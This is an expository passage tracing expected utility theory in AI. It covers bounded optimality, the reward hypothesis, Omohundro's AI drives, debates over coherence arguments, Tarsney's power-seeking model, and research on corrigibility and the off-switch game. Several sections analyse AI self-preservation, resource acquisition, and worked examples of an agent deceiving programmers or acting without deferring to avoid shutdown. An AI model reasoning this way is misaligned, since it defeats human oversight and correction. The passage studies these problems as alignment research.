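By the end of the 1990s expected utility was back at the center of AI. Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, reported a surge of interest in Bayesian decision theory over the previous five years. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. They organized the whole subject around the rational agent, which chooses the action it expects to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, later called Savage's version of expected utility the de facto theory of rationality in AI and reinforcement learning.

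The performance measure is a standard for judging the agent from outside. A thermostat can perform well by that standard without representing any goal. Russell and Norvig described several designs, from agents that only react to what they perceive to agents that compare the utilities of possible results. The textbook definition therefore does not imply that an intelligent machine contains a utility function, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that a person contains one.

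Someone also has to supply the performance measure. In *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1999), Doyle and Thomason describe a man named Aethelred who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. This leaves out most of what he cares about, including the health worries that are one reason for the plan. A good planner would describe what retiring at 60 might involve and be ready to question the goal. A program that used Aethelred's statement as its performance measure would only look for the best way to have him retire at 60.

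### Bounded optimality

Russell soon criticized the definition he had helped to establish, arguing that no machine can meet it. In the notation he used with Subramanian, an agent function f gives the agent's action after every possible sequence of perceptions, and V(f, E) is the expected utility that f achieves in a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the f with the highest V. But choosing an action takes time, during which the environment can change. A chess program could in principle search every line of play to the end, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. It could instead decide which calculations are worth making, but this also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

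Russell and Subramanian proposed optimizing the program rather than each action. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility in that environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold roughly 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them gets the best possible results against a given group of chess grandmasters under tournament rules. Some program is therefore certain to be bounded-optimal, even if none is perfectly rational.

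In a small example, an agent has three ways to reach a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is 8 seconds away, it should use the 7-second method. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if it has no answer by then. The 7-second method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the agent runs the 2-second method and then the 5-second one, it has a 50% chance of getting 0.2 and a 30% chance of getting 0.5, for an expected value of 0.25, and no other order does better.

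Limits on computation can also change what is rational in a game. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, players who can calculate without limit defect in every round in equilibrium. But Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that if the players are simple enough machines, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

Knowing that a best program exists does not help much in finding it. Russell and Subramanian found best programs only for very simple agents, such as a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. They thought the strict standard was probably too demanding for larger problems, so they defined a looser one: a program that, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine. Both standards drop the assumption of unlimited computation, but they still require probabilities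 for the environments and a utility function, which the designer has to choose.

Ortega and colleagues returned to satisficing. Their agent draws options at random, favoring those it has reason to think are good. The higher an option's utility, the more likely the agent is to accept it, and a single setting controls how selective the agent is. Search time depends on how common good options are, not on the total number of options, so the method can handle a list too long for anyone to read.

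### Reward and utility

A utility function summarizes an agent's preferences, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that a designer sets for planning or training, and it may not match what anyone wants. If the factory owner mistypes the cost of a repair as 40, a learning program will learn never to repair the machine, even though the owner still prefers the old policy.

A reward also applies to a single step, while a utility applies to the whole history. Suppose the owner runs a good machine in the first week, repairs it in the second and runs it again in the third. The discounted rewards add up to 10 + 0.8 × (−4) + 0.64 × 10 = 13.2. If the rewards are right, 13.2 is the utility of that three-week history.

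The zero point is arbitrary for utilities but can matter for rewards. A robot that gets a reward of −1 for each step it spends in a maze, and nothing once it is out, will look for the shortest way out. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step in the maze, making it +1, the robot will do best by staying inside.

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some reward. This is trivially true if a goal is just a way of behaving. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, one can pick any policy and give each action a reward of +1 if it follows the policy and −1 if it does not. But to write this reward, a designer must already know what the agent should do in every state. The hypothesis is more interesting if a goal is a set of preferences about what happens.

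### From preferences to discounted rewards

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what these preferences must be like. They started from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history has a utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this change may depend on everything that happened before, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward depends only on the latest step.

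To get a reward of that kind, one more axiom is needed. Let t be a single step, let A and B be lotteries over what might follow, and let t·A mean "first t, then A". The axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

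This is easier to read in terms of utilities. Setting the expected utilities of the two sides equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting the same step in front of A and B can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it, and it must shrink all such differences in the same proportion. It follows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every A. Call this number r(t), the reward for step t. Then

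u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

We can split off the first step of what follows in the same way, and then the next. If the empty history has a utility of zero, the utility of a history with steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ(t) is the same for every step, this is the usual sum of discounted rewards. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit a sum of this form satisfies all five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had used a weaker condition, that putting the same step before two options never changes which is better. Their condition allows γ(t) to be greater than 1, so some steps can make everything after them count for more.

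Some reasonable goals violate the new axiom. Suppose a guard should check each of two doors once, in either order. After the first check, the better door is the one the guard hasn't checked. Which door is better therefore depends on the first step, so no reward based only on the latest step can express the goal. The designer can solve this by including the last door checked in the description of the state. If a goal depends on a long past, the state has to include all of the relevant past.

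Other goals conflict with the original four axioms. A factory might want to produce as much as possible while keeping its expected emissions at or below 10 tons. Plan A makes 2 units of output and emits 10 tons. Plan B makes 5 units but emits 15 tons, so the factory prefers A. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the factory runs its chosen plan or shuts down for the day, with no output and no emissions. Both plans then meet the limit on average, and B produces more, so the factory prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals like this fall outside the reward hypothesis. But limits on averages are common in engineering and regulation, and a designer who sets one does not seem to have made a mistake.

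A designer may also want safety to come before any amount of speed. This preference violates the continuity axiom, because the designer would not accept even a tiny added risk of an accident for a faster trip. Melvin Hausner studied such preferences in a 1953 RAND report. In his theory, each outcome gets a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only when the earlier ones are tied.

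Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward for preferences that satisfy all five axioms. But designers must tell the algorithm which histories are better, and they often do not know. Bellman saw a similar obstacle to applying control theory to social problems. He wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus reprints, that "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". Other researchers would try to infer rewards from what people do.

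## The argument that advanced AI will maximize utility, 2007–2026

Russell and Norvig's textbook offered expected utility as a standard for people who design agents. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on programs that could improve themselves, argued that an advanced AI system would turn itself into an expected utility maximizer whatever its designers built it from. He thought it would then try to stay switched on, protect its goals and gather resources.

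Omohundro set out the argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and at a conference in San Francisco that September, as recorded in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He published a shorter paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in 2008.

### From self-improvement to expected utility

The argument starts with any system that picks actions to achieve a goal and can change its own software. Such a system has a reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm would help with everything it does afterwards. But a change that accidentally altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, from then on, so it also has a reason to study itself and state its goals clearly before changing anything. If it has more than one goal, it needs a way to weigh them. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide which to play next, and a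 utility function would settle this.

Omohundro told the San Francisco audience that a science for predicting such machines already existed, begun by von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s and extended by Savage, Aumann and others. In a 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he cited their "remarkable expected utility theorem". As he stated it, any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility and updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, or others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return.

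Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms and does not mention exploitation. Omohundro deliberately replaced the axioms because he thought it hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would obey a particular list of them, and much easier to argue that breaking them would leave it worse off. He called the places where this would happen "vulnerabilities".

Suppose you prefer being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. You will drive in a circle and return with less fuel. Philosophers call a series of choices a money pump if the agent finds each step acceptable but ends up worse off by its own preferences. The other vulnerabilities Omohundro describes involve uncertainty, such as accepting sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Savage had used the same kind of argument on Samuelson in 1950.

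People and animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro recalled a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit only if birds had evolved among shiny bumpers. Competitors in a market likewise punish only the mistakes that someone has found a way to exploit. But a self-improving system can search its own design for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet, and fix them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that all such systems would converge on the rational agent of economics. He granted that this agent is a poor model of people but expected it to fit AI systems much better.

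### Omohundro's drives

The second half of the argument asks what a utility maximizer would do. Almost every goal takes space, time, matter and energy to achieve, so Omohundro derived four "drives" that should appear whatever the goal is:

- Efficiency: getting more out of the resources the system already has.
- Self-preservation: avoiding destruction, shutdown and changes to its goals.
- Acquisition: getting more resources.
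- Creativity: finding new ways to turn resources into utility.

Omohundro's main example was a chess robot. Once switched off, it can play no more games, so being switched off scores very low on its utility function. The robot will therefore try to prevent this, even though no programmer gave it a goal of surviving. With a long enough time horizon, it might even try to acquire a spaceship, because most of the available matter and energy is in space. Omohundro argued that a system will follow these drives unless its goals give it a definite reason not to.

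A maximizer would usually protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Omohundro listed three exceptions. The first two arise when a utility function refers to itself or takes up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting parts of it. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is a commitment of the kind that Schelling studied. An agent might deter rivals by making itself value revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and showing them that it has done so.

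The wording of the goal also matters. If a chess robot's utility is the number in a register that counts its wins, the robot can raise that number without playing chess. Omohundro thought a designer could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what should happen in the world.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the second half of the argument as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Commonly proposed examples are surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better and gaining resources.

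The standard illustration is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney traces this example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such a system would resist being reprogrammed, since a version with another goal would make fewer paperclips, and it might convert all the matter in the solar system into paperclips without hating anyone. If the orthogonality thesis is true, we cannot count on an intelligent machine to recognize that this goal is pointless.

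Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the first half of the argument, the step from exploitability to utility. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website he helped found, retells Omohundro's story with pizza. Someone with circular preferences pays a penny to trade one slice for another, makes two more trades that seem like improvements, and ends up with the original slice and a penny less. This strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The page suggests that it might be possible to prove that an agent must be following dominated strategies if its behavior does not fit any consistent ordering of preferences.

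Yudkowsky turned this suggestion into a firm claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He wrote that a large family of "coherence theorems" all point to expected utility, and that no rival theory of decision has comparable support. Alignment researchers came to call this reasoning the coherence argument. Its premises are that agents that do not maximize expected utility choose dominated strategies, and that advanced AI will not choose dominated strategies. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will maximize expected utility.

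### From a norm to a prediction

In the 1950s Savage and Allais argued about whether a rational person ought to obey the axioms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used the same mathematics to predict what machines will do, and a prediction needs different evidence from a claim about how people ought to choose. When Savage caught himself breaking his own axioms, he could call it an error and keep the theory. But if an AI system breaks them, the prediction is wrong, unless something later causes the system to change.

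Omohundro argued that an AI system will change itself into a utility maximizer. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his 2008 paper, objects that a theorem about exploitable agents does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximizer. It also notes that Omohundro assumed a desire for self-improvement, which some humans lack.

Even if a system wants to improve, the money pump also gives it no reason to drop one circular preference rather than another. Someone with circular preferences about Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley can break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and each choice leaves a different city ranked first. Whichever preference the system drops, it gives up something it wanted, although Omohundro's own argument implies that it should protect its goals. It could instead keep all three preferences and refuse the trade that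 would complete the circle.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect expected utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each step and 0 to every other history. Nobody can exploit this robot, but it has no use for money or spaceships.

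The same trick works for any behavior, just as a designer can write a reward that fits any policy. If every possible machine maximizes some utility function over histories, then knowing that a machine maximizes utility doesn't help us predict what it will do. Omohundro's drives arise only if the utility function places value on results that resources help bring about.

The money pump argument has a similar problem. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money and has a reason to change if it cares only about the flavor it ends up with, but not if it enjoys this particular sequence of trades. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who used this example, concluded that no predictions follow from coherence arguments until someone specifies what the agent has preferences about.

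Katja Grace replied to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, while granting that the situations in which an agent would lose out may never arise. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell considered agents whose preferences are only about the state of the world at some final time. They showed that, for such agents, some policies are not optimal under any utility function except one that rates all final states equally.

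To see why, imagine a robot that can move to any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. When it stays in room 1, it could have moved to room 2, so room 1 must be at least as good as room 2. When it starts in room 2, the same reasoning shows that room 2 is at least as good as room 1. This holds for every pair of rooms, so all three must be equally good.

The theorem resolves Shah's objection only for agents that we already know care about final results, and we have to find out separately whether a given AI system does. It also assumes that each room has a numerical value, which excludes a robot that cannot compare the rooms.

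### The missing theorem

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which he posted under the initials EJT, is about such gaps in an agent's preferences. He looked up the theorems that alignment researchers had cited and found that none supported the first step of the coherence argument.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
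| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability lead to bets that lose for sure | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

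Thornley thinks the mistake goes back to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. The proof leaves out completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Without that axiom, an agent can avoid circular preferences and still have preferences that no single utility function fits. For example, it might prefer A to B and B to C but have no view on how A compares with C.

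Aumann had doubted completeness in 1962, and the question now was whether a money pump could force a machine to have complete preferences. In Thornley's example, A is a Fabergé egg and B is a long-lost wedding album. You don't prefer either one, but you aren't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg would not make you prefer it. A− is the egg minus a dollar.

Someone offers you the album for the egg (A). You have no preference between the two, so you may well accept. They then offer you A− for the album. You have no preference here either, so you may accept again. You now have A−, although you could have kept A, which you prefer. You have followed a dominated strategy, even though neither trade went against your preferences.

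But your preferences did not require you to do it. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down A, so you refuse A− and keep the album. An agent that follows this policy can have any number of gaps and still avoid every money pump of this type.

Thornley proved that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it reasons backward from the last one. Suppose the agent has given up A for a choice between B and C. It would have done this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If the policy now forbids B because B is worse than A, the agent is left with C. It cannot prefer B to C, because then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, and the agent would not have given up A.

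A commenter described a case in which the policy fails. An agent turns down one gamble, X, for a more promising one, but is unlucky and gets something worse than X. If someone then offers a slightly worse version of X that is still better than what the agent has, it should accept, but the policy requires it to refuse. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has not resolved any uncertainty in the meantime.

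He also considered philosophers' best money pumps, from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson's case for completeness depends on the principle that a rational choice takes into account only what can still happen. Once you have the album, the egg you gave up should not affect whether you accept A−. Thornley replied that a prediction about AI requires that advanced systems will actually disregard what they turned down, and they have a good reason not to, since remembering it protects them from loss. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they cannot support the prediction either.

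In an earlier post, *Why subagents?*, Wentworth had suggested a more cautious policy: trade only for something you strictly prefer. A robot that followed this policy and could not compare the three rooms would stay where it was, which is exactly the behavior that no interesting utility function explains. The policy also keeps you from ending up with A−. But if someone offered you the album for your egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, you would refuse the first trade and miss the dollar.

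### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters thought the title was wrong. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because somebody might reject one of Arrow's assumptions. Their objection does not affect Thornley's main point. Whatever people call a "coherence theorem", the coherence argument still needs a theorem about dominated strategies, and none of the theorems on the list is adequate.

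Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing part. He argued that an agent with circular preferences can be led through a series of trades that loses it money, known as a money pump, so an agent that avoids such losses must have transitive preferences. If an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would not object because it had no preference between them. He argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy would refuse the one swap that would complete the loss.

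Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that is incoherent and not dominated. Thornley told him to imagine an agent as powerful as he liked, with preferences like those about A, A− and B. Another comment noted that passing up free money is also dominated behavior. That is true, but a gap in an agent's preferences need not make it do this. Someone who can't compare an apple with a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

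Charlie Steiner raised a more worrying objection for Thornley, arguing that after enough choices such an agent will behave like one with complete preferences. The agent cannot later choose anything worse than an option it has turned down. If it refuses the album and keeps the egg, it must from then on act as if it preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. Thornley accepted that this can happen, but replied that it might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter pointed out that the agent has to remember what it turned down, which takes resources.

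Thornley said he had become less convinced that we should assume agents foresee later trades when predicting what advanced AI will do. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it may pick C, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw the trades would know that picking C leads to A minus two cents, so it would pick A at the start. Without such foresight, Thornley thought, there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

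Foresight would also lead the same agent to pay a penny to get A immediately and avoid the later trades. If there were no later trades, it might take C even when A was free. Adding options that the agent can always refuse thus makes C less attractive. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

By the end of the discussion, the disagreement was smaller than the title suggests. One commenter held that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer, and Thornley replied that this could well be right. He was arguing against the claim that money pumps will turn a powerful agent into an expected utility maximizer if it doesn't start out as one. Omohundro had made that claim, and Thornley's policy is a good answer to it.

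Gaps in an agent's preferences do not by themselves make it safe. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem represents such an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions, and if staying switched on scores higher on every function in the set, the agent will still prefer to stay on. It matters where the gaps are, and Thornley has since proposed shutdown designs that put them in chosen places.

### Completeness by design

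A simpler reason many AI systems have complete preferences is that engineers gave them a single number to optimize. Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines the consequences in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). A self-driving car has to balance safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Its planning software typically gives each a weight, adds up the weighted penalties for each possible path and picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, but they don't claim that the result is a defensible judgment about how to distribute risk.

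Wang contrasts this with a hard choice, such as the one Jean-Paul Sartre described to illustrate human freedom, in which a student had to decide whether to join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. Neither option seemed better, and slightly improving one would not have settled the choice. A program that adds up weighted scores can never be in this position, because two totals are either equal or unequal.

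Some programs list every Pareto optimal option instead of adding up the scores. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. In a study of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated organ may travel, and recorded deaths, distances and regional differences in access for each. They could then discard the rules that were not Pareto optimal and let policymakers choose among the rest.

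Such a list still does not show which choices are hard. It can include both three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, whether a shopper is indifferent between them, prefers one, or cannot compare them. Wang calls this the identification problem and thinks it can be solved, perhaps with an ensemble. A program might at least represent a gap in preferences by using two utility functions that must agree, as in Aumann's example. Wang thinks it will be harder for a machine to resolve a hard choice by forming a new preference, as people sometimes do after thinking it over, because the machine would have to be allowed to modify its own objectives.

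Wang treats large language models separately. A model can discuss several objectives and call a choice hard, but when it recommends Lisbon over Barcelona for a vacation, it is not choosing between the cities for itself. Its answer therefore does not settle whether its own preferences have gaps.

### Does power-seeking follow?

The second half of Omohundro's argument, that an AI system maximizing expected utility will seek power, needs separate support. Tarsney tested this step with a mathematical model in which an agent makes a finite series of choices that ends in one of several outcomes. He defined power as the ability to bring about many different lotteries over those outcomes.

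Tarsney drew the agent's utility function at random to represent our ignorance of its goals. He required only that the draw favor no outcome in advance, give every possible utility function some chance, and exclude agents that are indifferent to everything. A goal is then convergent if a random agent is more likely than not to pursue it.

In the simplest case, one position lets the agent bring about every lottery available in another position, and some others. A random agent is then more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first position, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect which lottery it gets, while a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by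 doing nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking by power, however one defines it, can then predict the random agent's choice in every case. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, suppose the agent must choose between two kinds of power:

- Veto: rule out one outcome, and get each of the other three with a probability of 1/3.
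- Boost: raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and get each of the other three with a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, while one that is hard to please assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. The highest expected utility each can achieve is as follows.

| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
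| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants the veto and the second wants the boost. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts behavior.

The prediction is much firmer for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A maximizer would rank no other position higher, and it would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive. The argument is therefore strongest if one AI system could overpower everyone else, and much weaker in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life.

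An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without leaving others with less. If everyone in a group of friends ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

Tarsney assumed expected utility maximization, though he is skeptical of the coherence argument for it. He did not argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws. Developers train these systems on particular data for particular purposes, which could produce an agent that dislikes seeking power or uses it well. But he noted that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

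## Alignment as a game between a person and a machine, 2015–2026

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it cannot win games once it is off. In 2015 four researchers tried and failed to write a goal that would give such a robot no reason to care about its off switch. Three of them, including Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. Two later approaches each drop one of the researchers' assumptions. The first makes the machine unsure of its goal, and the second gives it incomplete preferences.

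### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an expected utility maximizer with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
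- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design uses the normal utility function until the programmers press the shutdown button, then switches to one that rewards shutting down. The size of that reward is hard to set. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by deceiving them, but normal operation is then worth only 9. If shutting down is worth 0, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and deception has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives them.

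A large reward creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, an honest agent expects 15. But if the agent can misbehave on purpose, with the same loss as before, and raise the chance of a press to 90%, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 removes both incentives. The range narrows as manipulation gets easier, and if manipulation takes no effort, only a reward of exactly 10 works. The right reward also changes with the agent's prospects, since an agent that wins a lottery, for example, has more to lose from shutdown.

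Soares and colleagues therefore tried a variation on "utility indifference", a technique by their co-author Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward. If the agent's first action is a, the utility of shutting down gets an extra term

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where U_N is the normal utility function, U_S is the one for shutdown, and E is the expected value. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, and will not pay anything to influence it. Soares and colleagues proved that, until a press comes, such an agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

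This creates two new problems. If the agent writes the software for some heavy machinery, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button. It may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over the unpressed cases is 10, and the extra term raises the utility of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this does not make heads more likely.

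### Learning goals from behavior

Programmers who write down a goal for a machine may get it wrong. The machine might instead work out what people want by watching them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a given policy is optimal and infers the reward function from it.

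Usually many reward functions fit the same behavior. The factory owner in the discussion of Bellman's equation, for example, repairs a machine whenever it is worn. An observer who knows everything except the repair cost can conclude only that it is at most about 6.3. If the observer does not know the other payoffs either, even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

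Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two further problems. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should not learn to want coffee for itself. Making coffee efficiently is also a poor way to teach the robot, because a good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

They therefore described alignment as a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. The game starts with a random draw of θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities for θ, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, choose actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

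This is a game of incomplete information, and θ is the human's type in Harsanyi's sense. Harsanyi's theory also covers governments with conflicting aims, but here the human and the robot have the same payoffs, and the robot's only difficulty is that it does not know them. The game therefore assumes that designers can build a robot whose sole aim is to benefit the human.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth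 1, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.04 in the human's step and gains 3.2 in the robot's.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same idea to revisit the shutdown problem. A robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. Only the human knows U. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also propose the plan and let the human decide, or switch itself off. The table gives the payoff both players receive.

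| | Human allows the plan | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lets the human decide | U | 0 |
| Robot acts without asking | U | U |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the human always judges correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so deferring yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot leaves its switch alone because the human's decision is useful information.

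Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

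This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot acts without asking.

The limit also depends on the robot's confidence. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, it won't defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly sure will refuse to defer for the same reason.

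Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which plans are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it created, and the loss was larger when it had more plans to choose from.

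### Noisily rational people

A fixed error rate is unrealistic, since people are less likely to choose wrongly when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a rule in which the human allows a plan worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where exp is the exponential function and β measures how unreliable the human is. If β is close to 0, the human almost always decides correctly. If β is very large, the decision is close to a coin toss. When there are more than two options, the rule gives each one a probability proportional to exp(U/β), so that worse options are less likely. A person who chooses this way is called noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

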